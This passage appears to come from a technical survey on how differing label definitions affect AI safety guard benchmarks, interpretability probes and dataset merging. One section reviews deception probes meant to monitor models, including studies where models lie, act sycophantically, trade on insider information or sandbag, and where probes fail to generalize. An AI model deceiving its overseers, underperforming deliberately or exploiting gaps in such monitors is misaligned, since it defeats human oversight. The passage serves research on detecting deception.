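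*Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026) reports a larger gap between labels and written rules. It compared a model's moderation decisions with moderators' past decisions on Reddit. On a random sample, the model's average F1 was 45.7%, but 92.3% of its decisions were defensible under the written rules, as were about 80% of the decisions counted as missed violations. The moderators weren't necessarily wrong, since vague rules can support either decision, and the paper rates 18% to 25% of cases as ambiguous. About 6% of the model's decisions matched the moderators' but were not defensible under the rules, and a score based on agreement counts these as correct.

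### The same images under five policies

Several benchmarks from 2026 avoid this ambiguity by including the policy in each question, so the right answer depends on both the item and the policy. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeEditBench, a set of 62 image pairs. Each pair consists of an unsafe image and a copy from which an image editor has removed only the offending detail. People labelled all the images under five policies, from L1, which permits everything, to L5, which prohibits even a kiss.

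The unsafe share rises from 0% under L1 to 59% under L5, so a guard that applied L1 perfectly would have an error rate of 59% under L5.

QwenGuard-7B, an image guard, has an F1 of 84.57 on the benchmark built for its own policy. On SafeEditBench, its F1 ranges from 13.56 under L2 to 66.02 under L4, partly because the share of unsafe images differs between policies. A high F1 can be misleading here. The general-purpose model GLM-4V-9B got every image wrong under L1, so it must have flagged them all. Under L5, its F1 of 73.37 was the highest of the 11 models compared, but a model that flagged every image would get about 74.

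Piao and colleagues also trained a model on one policy at a time and tested it on all five. After ordinary fine-tuning on L5, its F1 under L5 rose from 70.34 to 84.35, while its accuracy under L1 fell from 47.46% to 40.68%. Fine-tuning on L1 produced a model that classified every image as safe, which matches its training labels, since every image is safe under L1. Piao and colleagues instead interpret this result as a sign that guards can't generalize across policies.

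### Requiring the right answer under both policies

*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score that shows whether a model uses the policy, which a high F1 on such a benchmark doesn't show. Its benchmark, PolicyShiftBench, combines 265 images with 28 policy variants to make 2,000 questions. For instance, a medical policy permits nudity in an educational picture, while a family policy blocks it. For 262 of the images, the right answer is "safe" under some combinations of policies and "unsafe" under others.

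Three AI models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it shows a real weapon or a medical setting, and a majority vote settled disagreements. A program then assigned labels by applying each policy's fixed rule to those facts. Because the facts stay the same across policies, any change in an image's label must come from the rule. The facts can still be wrong, but people who answered the same questions without seeing the labels matched the recorded facts 88% of the time on one half of the benchmark and 90% on the other.

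The Policy Shift Score (PSS) works as follows:

1. Group the questions that share an image and a risk category, such as nudity.
2. Within each group, list every pair of questions with opposite right answers.
3. Count a pair as correct only if the model answers both questions correctly.
4. Average the share of correct pairs over all groups.

If two policies permit an image and a third blocks it, the group has two pairs. A model that answers correctly under the blocking policy and only one of the permissive ones gets 0.5 for that group.

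The table compares some of the results with two simple strategies. The figures for these strategies are this report's own calculations, based on the assumption that the answer to half the questions is "unsafe", which is roughly what the published accuracies imply.

| Model or strategy | Accuracy | F1 | PSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "unsafe" | 50 | 67 | 0 |
| Coin flips | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 52.2 | 59.2 | 3.2 |
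| GPT-5.4 | 67.8 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2 | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1 | 76.9 | 72.1 |

GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a specialized image guard, has a slightly higher F1 than GPT-5.4, but its PSS is far below what random guessing would achieve. It must be giving nearly the same verdict on an image regardless of the policy. An evaluator who looked only at F1 would still choose it over GPT-5.4.

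The team trained its own model, PolicyShiftGuard-7B, on matched pairs of this kind. It leads on all three averages, but half the benchmark uses the same policy families as its training data. On the other half, which has 12 new policies, Gemini has the higher accuracy (78.3 against 69.9) and F1 (74.2 against 67.0), while PolicyShiftGuard has the higher PSS (70.4 against 55.9). Evaluators should report both PSS and accuracy, because PSS leaves out questions that have no counterpart with the opposite answer and can therefore exceed accuracy.

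### Changing the policy for text

Similar tests exist for text. *FlexGuard* (2026) introduces FlexBench, in which the correct label for a prompt or response depends on whether enforcement is strict, moderate or loose. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) gave models the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky. Llama Guard often failed to flag insults and profanity as rude, although the policy defines that category. The general-purpose Llama 4 followed the policy.

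*LPG* (2026) took unsafe examples and deleted from the policy only the rule that each one broke, so that the right answer became "safe". Qwen3-4B gave that answer for 64% of the examples, and for 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a specialized guard model, did so for only 36%, although its F1 with the full policy was the highest of the three.

This test checks only the model's answer after the deletion, so a model that calls everything safe would always pass. Qwen3-4B had an F1 of only 26.9 with the full policy, so it may have missed many of the unsafe examples even before the deletion. Requiring the right answer both before and after the deletion, as PSS does for images, would prevent a model from passing by calling everything safe.

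A verdict can also change for no reason at all. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) therefore runs each model twice with identical input and subtracts how often the two verdicts differ:

excess flip rate = share of verdicts that change after an edit to the policy − share that change between identical runs

The excess should be close to zero when an edit changes only the policy's wording. When a strict version of the policy replaces a lenient one, verdicts should change on the items the two versions treat differently.

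## Concept alignment in a model's internal representations

A guard model can apply a new policy given in its prompt, but training fixes what a neuron or probe responds to. Researchers try to identify what that is by comparing the component's activity with human labels, so the component's score depends on how the annotators defined the concept.

### Scoring a neuron, a feature or a probe

The procedure is nearly the same for a single neuron and for a feature of a sparse autoencoder:

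1. Run the model on labelled items and record how strongly the component responds to each one.
2. Choose a threshold above which the component counts as active.
3. Compare the active items with the items that carry the concept's label.

The usual measure for step 3 is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = items both active and labelled / items active, labelled or both

IoU always ranks components in the same order as F1, because F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). AUC skips step 2. The table shows these measures for the 1,000 comments, using features that are either fully on or fully off. The last column adds 99,000 harmless comments.

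| Feature fires on | Labels | IoU | F1 | AUC | AUC with 100,000 comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Narrow | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Attacks | Broad | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Attacks and insults | Narrow | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.999 |
| Attacks and insults | Broad | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A feature that detects the narrow concept perfectly gets mediocre scores against broad labels, with an IoU of 0.33 and an AUC of 0.67. A feature that detects the broad concept perfectly has the same IoU against narrow labels, but its AUC barely falls below 1 when the concept is rare.

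*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) found a similar weakness in AUC by adding a concept's label to more inputs, chosen at random, which should lower the score on a good measure. IoU and F1 fell in more than 99% of cases, but AUC fell in only 59%. The study treats the labels as a prediction of the neuron's activity, whereas the table does the reverse, so in the study AUC fails to detect labels that are too broad rather than too narrow.

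A linear probe gives an activation vector x the score w·x + b, where the weight vector w is the probe's direction. Researchers often compare two probes by the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

Two definitions can produce very different directions from the same model and the same texts. Suppose a layer represents attacks as (1, 0), insults as (0, 1) and all other comments as (0, 0). A simple probe's direction is the average of the positive examples minus the average of the negative ones. That gives (1, −0.22) for narrow labels, which count only attacks as positive, and (0.33, 0.67) for broad labels, which also count insults. Each probe ranks the comments perfectly by its own labels, but the cosine between the two directions is only 0.24. The narrow probe scores insults below harmless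 comments, so its AUC on the broad labels is 0.33, which is worse than guessing.

### How Broden merged its labels

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced IoU scoring for the units of image networks. To get labels for many kinds of visual concept, it merged several datasets into one called Broden.

| Category | Classes | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | ADE |
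| Object | 584 | ADE, Pascal-Context |
| Part | 234 | ADE, Pascal-Part |
| Material | 32 | OpenSurfaces |
| Texture | 47 | Describable Textures Dataset |
| Colour | 11 | Generated automatically |

They used these merging rules:

- Every class corresponds to an English word, and labels that share a synonym become one class.
- Positions such as "left" and "top" don't matter. The Pascal label "left front cat leg" becomes both "cat" and "leg".
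- A list of 29 overly general synonyms, such as "machine" for "car", doesn't count.
- A label needs at least ten sample images.

These rules compare words rather than annotation guidelines, so they would merge two classes called "plant" even if one dataset's annotators marked only potted plants. The general label "leg" presumably also covers table legs, so a unit that responds only to animals' legs would score lower for not responding to table legs.

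Bau and colleagues guard against one kind of missing annotation by scoring a unit for a concept only on images that have at least one label from the concept's category, so the texture images don't count as images without cars. But a Pascal-Context image with any object label is used to score units for every object class, including classes that only ADE's annotators marked. A unit's correct response to an object from one of those classes would count as a false alarm.

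The choice of threshold also matters. Network Dissection sets each unit's threshold so that it is active at 0.5% of all image locations, and calls the unit a detector if its best IoU exceeds 0.04. Under the same rule, a unit would be active on five of the 1,000 comments. If all five were attacks, its IoU would be 0.05 with the narrow labels and 0.017 with the broad ones. It would therefore count as a toxicity detector only with the narrow labels. Bau and colleagues report that other IoU cutoffs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks, so comparing networks on the same labels is safer than claiming that a given unit detects a particular concept.

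A low score can also mean that the dataset lacks a label for what the unit detects. For one network's last convolutional layer, human raters accepted 71% of Network Dissection's labels and 91% of human-written descriptions. For the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. Bau and colleagues attribute the 37% figure to Broden's small range of colours and simple textures. Network Dissection labelled one unit in the fourth layer "crosswalk", where a person had written "horizontal lines".

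### The same neurons labelled with two datasets

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested how much these results depend on the labelled images. They ran Network Dissection twice on the same scene-recognition network, once with the ADE20k part of Broden (19,733 images) and once with the Pascal part (10,103 images). Both runs found a concept above the cutoff for 123 neurons. Of these, 60 received very different concepts according to the main text, but the number is 69 in the appendix. The table shows four neurons, with IoU in brackets.

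| Neuron | ADE20k | Pascal | Judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 386 | autobus (0.067) | bus (0.200) | Similar |
| 181 | plant (0.068) | potted plant (0.140) | Similar |
| 239 | pool table (0.069) | horse (0.171) | Very different |
| 257 | tent (0.042) | bus (0.279) | Very different |

About half of the labels therefore depend as much on the dataset as on the neuron. However, this result doesn't measure the effect of definitions, because the images changed along with the labels. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show whole rooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that such differences are the cause. Different definitions can't explain why neuron 239 was labeled both horse and pool table, so it probably responds to both objects or to something they share.

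They considered the second possibility and largely rejected it, because only seven of the 69 neurons exceeded the cutoff for both concepts on the same dataset. Differences in naming weaken that check. For 18 of the 69 neurons, the Pascal label is "bus", "airplane" or "train", and the listed IoU for that label on ADE20k is always zero. ADE20k's names for these objects are "autobus", "plane" and "railroad train", so the zeros may only mean that the Pascal label doesn't occur in ADE20k. Some of the 18 neurons may respond to vehicles in both datasets.

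Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested TCAV, a method that represents a concept as a direction inside the network. It trains a linear classifier to separate images with the concept from images without it, and uses the classifier's direction as the concept activation vector. For each of 32 concepts, including "chair" and "sky", they trained one vector on ADE20k and another on Pascal. Each vector detected its concept well in its own dataset, with an average AUC of 0.92 for ADE20k and 0.88 for Pascal. But the average cosine similarity between the two vectors for a concept was only 0.087 (the paper's text gives 0.078), and for "rock", "plate" and "sofa" it was slightly negative.

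Differences in annotators' rules could produce such angles, as in the example with attacks and insults. Different image backgrounds could too, because a classifier can use anything that tends to appear alongside a sofa. The paper doesn't report how well a vector trained on one dataset detects the concept in the other, which would show whether the angle matters in practice. To isolate the effect of the definitions, annotators would have to label the same images under both sets of rules.

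### Sparse-autoencoder features and human annotations

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to sparse autoencoders trained on image models. They use labels from CUB, which records 312 attributes of birds, and object labels from COCO. They count a feature as active on an image if its value is above zero, then compute its F1 score against the labels.

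A single concept may be spread over several features, one for a stripe pattern, say, and another for the belly region. The framework therefore also looks for small groups:

1. Pick the feature that best matches the images labelled with the attribute.
2. Set aside the labelled images on which that feature is active.
3. Pick the feature that best matches the remaining ones.
4. Stop at three features, or earlier if the next one doesn't raise the group's F1.

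A group of features counts as active when any of its members is. This helps when the labels are broader than the individual features. If an autoencoder has one feature for attacks and one for insults, the better of the two reaches an F1 of 0.80 on labels that cover both, and the pair reaches 1.00. Grouping doesn't help when the labels are narrower than the features, because adding features can't make a group fire less often.

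The framework also tests for features that match a label only because of something that usually accompanies it. Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute, such as a solid or a spotted breast, and checked whether the matched features switched on or off with the attribute. A good match with the labels did not guarantee a good result on this test. For one common type of autoencoder, matching on CUB improved as the number of features grew from 128 to 2,048, but the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply.

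Neither test checks how the annotators defined an attribute. The paper acknowledges that matching quality is "directly bounded by annotation quality and granularity", and that poor annotations also make the second test unreliable. But edited pairs could test these definitions. HateCheck's pair of comments, one with a protected group and one without, differs in exactly the property that separates hate speech from toxicity. A feature that responds equally to both comments tracks toxicity, the broader concept.

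Klotz and colleagues also trained an ordinary probe for each attribute, and all the autoencoders scored well below these probes. The gap shows that the image model holds information about the labels that no small group of autoencoder features captures. Good features could also score below the probes, because only the probes were trained on the labels and could learn the annotators' boundary from them.

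### Kinds of truth and kinds of lying

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained linear probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B and tested each probe on other datasets about truth or honesty. The datasets have different rules for the "false" or "lying" label.

| Data | What the label means |
|---|---|
| Definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements | The statement is false |
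| Ethical judgements | The verdict on an action ("This is wrong") is false |
| Sycophantic lying | The model gives up its earlier answer for the one the user prefers |
| Expectation-inverted lying | The statement is true, although the prompt asks the model to pretend to be dishonest |
| Insider trading, sandbagging and role-play | The model's own response is deceptive |

Every probe had an AUC above 0.95 on the kind of data it was trained on. Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth also worked well on the other four and on some of the deception data, but they barely beat chance on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying, with an AUC of about 0.55. The probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored below chance on the five kinds of truth, with an AUC of about 0.28. But a single probe trained on all the data did about as well on each kind as the best specialized probe.

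These results allow two readings. The datasets may label different things under one name, or the model may represent one thing in several ways.

The expectation-inverted data most clearly supports the first reading, because its labels are the reverse of literal truth. Reversing all the labels in a test changes an AUC of a to 1 − a, so a score of 0.28 becomes 0.72. The probe had therefore picked up something related to literal truth, but the dataset's labels reversed the sign. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) likewise argues that a below-chance score doesn't by itself show that a model has lost the information.

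But the reversed definition can't be the whole explanation. If it were, probes trained on ordinary true and false statements would have an AUC near zero on the expectation-inverted data. Their AUC is about 0.55, or 0.45 when the same data is labeled by literal truth. The probes detect neither literal truth nor broken expectations once the prompt asks for dishonesty, so the prompt must also change the activations in a way that affects these probes.

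For sycophancy, the study labels an answer a lie if the model changed its answer to please the user, whether or not the new answer is right. A rule based on falsehood would not label the new answer a lie if it were right.

| What the model does | Changed answer | False answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gives up a right answer for the user's wrong one | Lie | Lie |
| Gives up a wrong answer for the user's right one | Lie | Honest |
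| Keeps a wrong answer that the user shares | Honest | Lie |
| Keeps a right answer that the user shares | Honest | Honest |

Ying and colleagues repeated the test using only questions that the model had first answered correctly. That leaves the first and last rows, where the two rules agree. The truth probes still failed, so something other than the definition must have caused the failure.

One candidate is chat training. Probes trained on four of the kinds of truth reached an AUC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base version of Llama-3.3-70B and 0.62 in the chat version. The labelling rule was the same for both, although the models' answers may have differed. Ying and colleagues conclude that chat training moves sycophantic lying away from other kinds of falsehood in the model's internal representations, which supports the second reading.

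Their erasure experiments support the same conclusion. They removed the information that a linear probe could use to detect one kind of truth and trained new probes on what was left. Each new probe still did perfectly on the kind of data it was trained on, but some no longer worked on certain other kinds. The kinds of truth therefore seem to share only some directions, even where the labels follow the same rule.

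The success of the probe trained on all the data doesn't show which reading is right, because the probe had seen examples of every kind of data in the test. Its direction could be the sum of several specialized directions, each of which matters for only one kind of data. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility, partly because pushing a smaller Llama model's activations along the general direction made the model slightly worse at preferring right answers, while most of the specialized directions made it slightly better. A leave-one-dataset-out test would be more informative.

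### When a small cosine misleads

The study also found that the ordinary cosine is a poor guide to whether two probes do the same job. Its activation vectors have 8,192 dimensions, but the data vary along fewer than 200 of them. Differences between two probes in the remaining dimensions lower the cosine without affecting any prediction. Ying and colleagues therefore weight each dimension by how much the test data vary. With Σ for the covariance matrix of the test data, the similarity of two probes is

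w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ × w₂ᵀΣw₂)

This number accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. A probe trained on definitional truth reached an AUC of 0.99 on empirical statements, even though the ordinary cosine between it and the probe trained on empirical statements was near zero.

The small cosine similarities that Ramaswamy and colleagues found between TCAV's ADE20k and Pascal vectors are therefore weak evidence that the vectors detect different things. Recomputing the similarities with the weighted formula would not require new labels.

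### Evidence that would decide between the readings

For any concept, two experiments would show whether a probe fails to transfer between datasets because their definitions differ or for some other reason. In the first, annotators label the same texts under two definitions, and researchers train a probe on each set of labels. The activations are identical, so any difference between the probes beyond ordinary variation comes from the labels. In the second, annotators apply one definition to several kinds of text. If a probe still fails to transfer between them, differing definitions are not the cause.

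A failure in the second experiment wouldn't prove that the model represents the concept in several ways, because the probe might have learned something superficial about its training texts. For example, *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) describes a "reasoning" probe that learned to separate questions that need several steps from questions about single facts, but the two groups came from different datasets. One feature contributed to the probe's scores on 71 of the reasoning questions and none of the single-fact questions. This feature responds to comparisons such as "formal or casual", so it may detect the wording of questions in one dataset. Text pairs that differ only in the concept, like the edited images, would help to rule out such cues.

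### Deception probes outside their training data

Developers hope to use deception probes to monitor models, so it matters whether the probes work on unfamiliar kinds of deception. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-play scenarios with Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on three other datasets. Its AUC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider trading datasets, and 0.606 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms.

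They blame features specific to the role-play data. To test this, they broke the activations down into 100 components and searched for a small set that would let a probe trained on role-play do well on other datasets. With 8 to 15 components, the AUC rose to about 0.93 on the harder insider-trading test and 0.83 on sandbagging, close to the results of probes trained directly on those datasets. The probe's weights still came only from the role-play labels, so this performance would be surprising if "deceptive" meant something very different in the role-play data.

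However, the search chose the components using labels from the test datasets, so it may have adapted the probe to those datasets' definitions as well as removing superficial cues. When a language model chose the components from descriptions alone, the probe recovered 78% of the gain on insider trading but only 25% on sandbagging.

Yoo and Skapars don't check whether the labels mean the same thing in all four datasets. GPT-4o labelled each response honest, ambiguous or deceptive, and they dropped the ambiguous ones. Labels based on two different definitions of deception would probably differ most often on those responses, so the test may understate the mismatch a monitor would encounter in use.

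Two other 2026 papers show how much the definitions vary. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* compared eight earlier probes and found that some "deception" probes had in effect been trained to detect lies. *The Truth Was Never Gone* examined probes trained to tell honest instructions from deceptive ones. These probes did not consistently rank a model's actual lies above its honest answers, and they could separate the two kinds of instruction even when the response made no true-or-false claim.

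Even within one benchmark, "lie" can have several meanings. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) tested probes on four parts of a collection called Liars' Bench.

| Part | What counts as a lie |
|---|---|
| Convincing game | Claiming a property, such as being human, that contradicts the model's belief about itself |
| Gender secret | Denying knowledge of the user's gender after learning it in training |
| Harm-pressure choice | Choosing an answer that contradicts the model's established belief, in a harmful context |
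| Harm-pressure knowledge report | Misreporting what the model knows, in a harmful context |

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) points out that for some of these parts, a reader can't determine the label from the transcript alone. The label also depends on what the model believes, which the benchmark's creators established with separate, neutral prompts. If two models both reply "I don't know the answer to the question", only the one that answered it under the neutral prompts would be lying. The neutral prompts are therefore part of the label's definition, and different prompts could change the labels.

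Sycophancy datasets differ in the same way. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) labels a reply sycophantic only if it agrees with a false claim, whereas Ying and colleagues use a changed-answer rule. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) also labels agreement with false claims, but notes that in the strict sense the model must know that the claim is false. If a model agrees with a false claim because it believes it, the reply is sycophantic under the false-claim label, but not in the strict sense or under the changed-answer rule. A probe that tracked the model's beliefs perfectly would therefore lose points on data labelled only by whether the claim is false.

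*Telling FIBS* (2026) combines 28 families of data into 163,016 transcripts, labelled by whether they contain a falsehood that the model knows to be false. To check the labels after extensive filtering by language models, the team had Claude Fable 5 judge transcripts using the same definition for every dataset. Its verdicts contradicted the labels in an estimated 0.74% of cases. This rate is low, but it covers only the data left after filtering, so it doesn't show how often the original datasets disagreed. Claude may also share blind spots with the models that did the filtering.

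## Mapping labels onto a common taxonomy

When two datasets use a label differently, an evaluator can keep the original annotations and change only how the labels relate to each other. This costs much less than new annotation, but it can't recover a distinction that annotators never recorded.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What it loses | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswalk | Labels and a table of matches | One set of labels | Distinctions that the target schema lacks | Labels that overlap |
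| Coarsening | Labels and a shared parent for each group | Fewer, broader labels | All detail below the parent | Chains of overlaps that join everything |
| Partial labels | Each label as a set of finer classes | Predictions of the finer classes | Nothing recorded in the labels | Sources that the model can recognize |
| Masked loss | Labels, and a list of what each dataset annotates | One output per label name | Nothing, but some labels have few examples | Labels with one name and two rules |
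| Separate outputs | The original labels | One answer per dataset | A single answer for new items | Uses that need one definition |
| Rasch scaling | Individual annotators' ratings | A position on a scale | Differences that don't fit on one scale | Datasets with nothing in common |

### Five relations between two labels

Anyone building a crosswalk between datasets must decide how the items behind one label relate to the items behind another. *Multi-domain semantic segmentation with overlapping labels* (Bevandić, Oršić and colleagues, 2021) treats labels as sets for this purpose. Its datasets contain images, mostly of street scenes, in which every pixel has a class.

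| Relation | First label | Second label | Renaming the first as the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Cityscapes "sky" | Vistas "sky" | Always right |
| Narrower | Vistas "manhole" | Cityscapes "road" | Right, but loses detail |
| Broader | Cityscapes "road" | Vistas "manhole" | Wrong for most of the road |
| Overlapping | VIPER "truck" | Vistas "car" | Right for pickups, wrong for trucks |
| None | Cityscapes "road" | Cityscapes "car" | Always wrong |

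VIPER's "truck" covers trucks and pickups, while Vistas's "car" covers cars, pickups and vans. Suppose 100 vehicles labelled "truck" in VIPER include 70 trucks and 30 pickups. By Vistas's rule, keeping the label "truck" mislabels the 30 pickups, and changing it to "car" mislabels the 70 trucks. No one-to-one mapping can get all 100 right, because the VIPER label doesn't record which vehicles are pickups.

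Text datasets have the same problem. In the cybersecurity dataset DNRTI, the label "Tool" covers named malware as well as legitimate software such as PowerShell and Word. *Label Unification for Cross-Dataset Generalization in Cybersecurity NER* maps "Tool" to "system" and concludes that no mapping would have worked well.

The relation between two labels is often hard to determine from their written definitions. The cybersecurity team matched one dataset's "Infrastructure" to another's "System" because the definitions seemed to agree, and discovered that the second label was much narrower only when they looked at models' predictions. They also found that CyNER labels the code names of hacker groups as malware, not as organizations. One sentence appears in two of their datasets. After the mapping, one version labels "malicious attachments" as malware and "spear-phishing" as a vulnerability,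 while the other labels neither.

Automation makes it easier to write a crosswalk but doesn't remove this difficulty. *Sound Effects Dataset Unification With the Universal Category System* (2026) assigns each tag to a category using a list of synonyms, then resolves conflicts between a sound file's tags. Like Broden's merging rules, this method compares words rather than guidelines. Some large projects do compare definitions. B²NER, which maps 54 datasets to more than 400 entity types, splits and renames types whose definitions conflict, according to *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*.

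### Coarsening to a shared parent

One way to handle overlapping labels is to merge them into a broader one. *Using Small Language Models to Reverse-Engineer Machine Learning Pipelines Structures* (2026) describes a general procedure for doing this with two taxonomies of data science project stages. Three experts match terms between the taxonomies, and a term can have any number of matches. Each group of terms connected by matches then becomes one class.

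The result is consistent if the matches are right, but it may not be very informative. VIPER's "truck", Vistas's "car" and ADE20k's "van" all include pickups, so the procedure would merge the three into something like "vehicle". It does even worse with the narrow and broad definitions of toxicity from the 1,000-comment example.

| Label | What the comment may be |
|---|---|
| Narrow "toxic" | Attack |
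| Narrow "not toxic" | Insult or neither |
| Broad "toxic" | Attack or insult |
| Broad "not toxic" | Neither |

Both schemas label attacks "toxic" and harmless comments "not toxic", but insults are "not toxic" under the narrow definition and "toxic" under the broad one. Merging labels that overlap therefore puts all four into one class, which covers every comment. Coarsening is useful when one schema subdivides the classes of another, but it can't reconcile two yes-or-no labels with different boundaries.

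An evaluator can also coarsen a model's predictions without changing its training labels. The cybersecurity team did this by adding the probabilities of the fine labels under each coarse one. If a model assigns a phrase probabilities of 0.30 for "hacker group", 0.25 for "security team" and 0.45 for "malware", the coarse answer is "organization", with a probability of 0.55, even though "malware" is the most likely fine label.

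Coarsening labels before training did worse. In the version of the cybersecurity paper that uses the language model RoBERTa, training on all four datasets with coarse labels lowered F1 on each by 6 to 11 points compared with training on that dataset alone. The team suspects conflicting annotations but notes that other effects of training may contribute. The mixed results for joint training described earlier come from a different version of the paper.

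### Splitting labels and leaving the unknown part unscored

Bevandić and colleagues go in the opposite direction and split labels until no two overlap. They apply three rules:

- If two labels are the same, they become one class.
- If one label is broader, it becomes the narrower label plus a class for the remainder.
- If two labels overlap, they become three classes, one for the shared part and one for each remainder.

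Each original label is then a set of these finer classes. It is a partial label, because it narrows down the right class without always identifying it. "Road" in Cityscapes, for instance, allows eight Vistas classes, including "crosswalk" and "pothole". The training loss for an item with label c is

loss = −ln (sum of the probabilities of all classes that c allows)

Suppose a model gives a comment probabilities of 0.5 for "attack", 0.3 for "insult" and 0.2 for "neither". If the comment's label is the broad "toxic", which covers attacks and insults, the loss is −ln 0.8 = 0.22. If the label is the narrow "not toxic", which covers everything except attacks, the loss is −ln 0.5 = 0.69. In the first case, the loss doesn't depend on how the model divides the 0.8 between attacks and insults, so the model isn't penalized for a distinction the annotators didn't make.

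Scoring only the parent class in a hierarchy when the child classes are unknown works on the same principle. But each class in a simple tree has only one parent, and pickups would need two. Bevandić and colleagues note that earlier hierarchical models could handle labels with different levels of detail but couldn't train on overlapping classes.

Their most relevant experiment tests whether a model can learn a class that no dataset labels separately. They split the Cityscapes training images into two halves. In one half, they merged cars, buses and trucks into "four-wheels-vehicle", and in the other, they merged cars, bicycles and motorcycles into "personal-vehicle", so neither half had a separate label for cars.

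| Training method | IoU for cars | Average IoU over 19 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the merged labels | 0 | 58.7 |
| Keep each half's labels as separate classes | 91.1 | 67.6 |
| Partial labels | 93.6 | 74.3 |
| Original, unmerged labels | 94.4 | 76.2 |

Insults are in the same position as the cars. An insult's broad label leaves two possibilities, attack or insult, and its narrow label leaves insult or neither. Only "insult" fits both labels, so a model could learn to recognize insults even though neither dataset labels them separately.

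This works only if the model can't distinguish the datasets. If it can, it may label everything toxic an "attack" on the broad site and everything non-toxic "neither" on the narrow one. These predictions fit every label, so the loss is close to zero even though the model never learns to identify insults. The two halves of Cityscapes were hard to distinguish because they came from one project with one camera model. Comments from two websites would be a harder test because they would be easier to distinguish.

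The gains on datasets from different projects were smaller. After joint training on WildDash 2 and Vistas, partial labels gave an average IoU of 56.2 on WildDash 2 and 44.4 on Vistas, while keeping all the labels as separate classes gave 55.3 and 43.1. For Cityscapes and Vistas, the differences were at most 0.3 points.

Some labelling differences are impractical to resolve by splitting classes. Vistas labels a car's windows as part of the car, while VIPER labels whatever is visible through the glass. Resolving this exactly would require classes such as "person through glass" and nearly double the number of classes, so Bevandić and colleagues ignored the difference.

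The main advantage for evaluation is that a model trained this way can predict labels under each dataset's own definition. *Weakly supervised training of universal visual concepts for multi-domain semantic segmentation* (2022), which uses the same approach, describes how to calculate the probability of a dataset's class by adding the probabilities of the finer classes in it. A toxicity classifier with the classes "attack", "insult" and "neither" could be scored against the narrow labels using its "attack" probability, and against the broad ones using the sum of its "attack" and "insult" probabilities.

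### Computing the loss only on labels a dataset has

A masked loss requires only a list of the labels that each dataset's annotators looked for, whereas partial labels require someone to work out how all the classes relate. The model has a yes-or-no output for each label, and during training an item affects only the outputs for labels on its dataset's list. A gene dataset then no longer teaches the model that diseases are non-entities. The output mask in the breast cancer study was instead applied to the answers of a classifier that had already been trained.

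Öhman and Koufakou (2026), in *Fear Is Not Always Fear*, use a masked loss to train on three emotion datasets together: GoEmotions (Reddit comments, 27 emotions), XED (film subtitles, eight emotions) and BRIGHTER (social media). The mask only skips labels that a dataset lacks, so it doesn't help with the five emotions that all three share, such as fear and surprise, which the datasets label by different rules. Giving each shared emotion a single output lowered the score by 0.041 on BRIGHTER, 0.050 on GoEmotions and only 0.007 on XED, compared with training on each dataset alone.

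### A separate output for each dataset

The alternative is to treat every dataset's labels as different until shown otherwise. The datasets share most of a network, but each has its own output layer, or head, for its labels. In Öhman and Koufakou's study, using separate heads made up for the loss on BRIGHTER and part of the loss on GoEmotions. In the cybersecurity study, scores ranged from 1 point below to 3 points above those of separate models.

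Yuan and Rizoiu (2022), in *Detect Hate Speech in Unseen Domains using Multi-Task Learning*, are an early example of this approach with many definitions of hate. They trained a single BERT language model with one head for each of nine datasets, including a new one of tweets by American public figures. Each head learns its dataset's definition, but a new dataset has no head. They tried two solutions, both of which reduce all labels to "harmful" and "harmless":

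- The heads vote, and the majority decides.
- A new head learns from all the available datasets together.

The vote and the new head both bring back the problem that separate heads avoid. The vote gives the definition that most of the datasets happen to share, and the new head gives more weight to larger datasets. The mapping is also inconsistent, because it counts offensive tweets in the Davidson dataset as harmful but not profanity in the Mandl dataset.

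In a leave-one-dataset-out test on nine datasets, the joint model beat every model trained on just one other dataset in seven cases. Its macro-F1 was highest on Gab (0.87) and Reddit (0.85), two datasets by the same team, and much of this came from training on one when it was tested on the other. A model trained on Gab alone scored 0.84 on Reddit. The joint model did badly on Waseem. The paper reports its score there as 0.38 in one place and 0.50 in another, while a model trained only on the public figures' tweets scored 0.60. Yuan and Rizoiu suggest that a general model is at a disadvantage on labels as specific as Waseem's.

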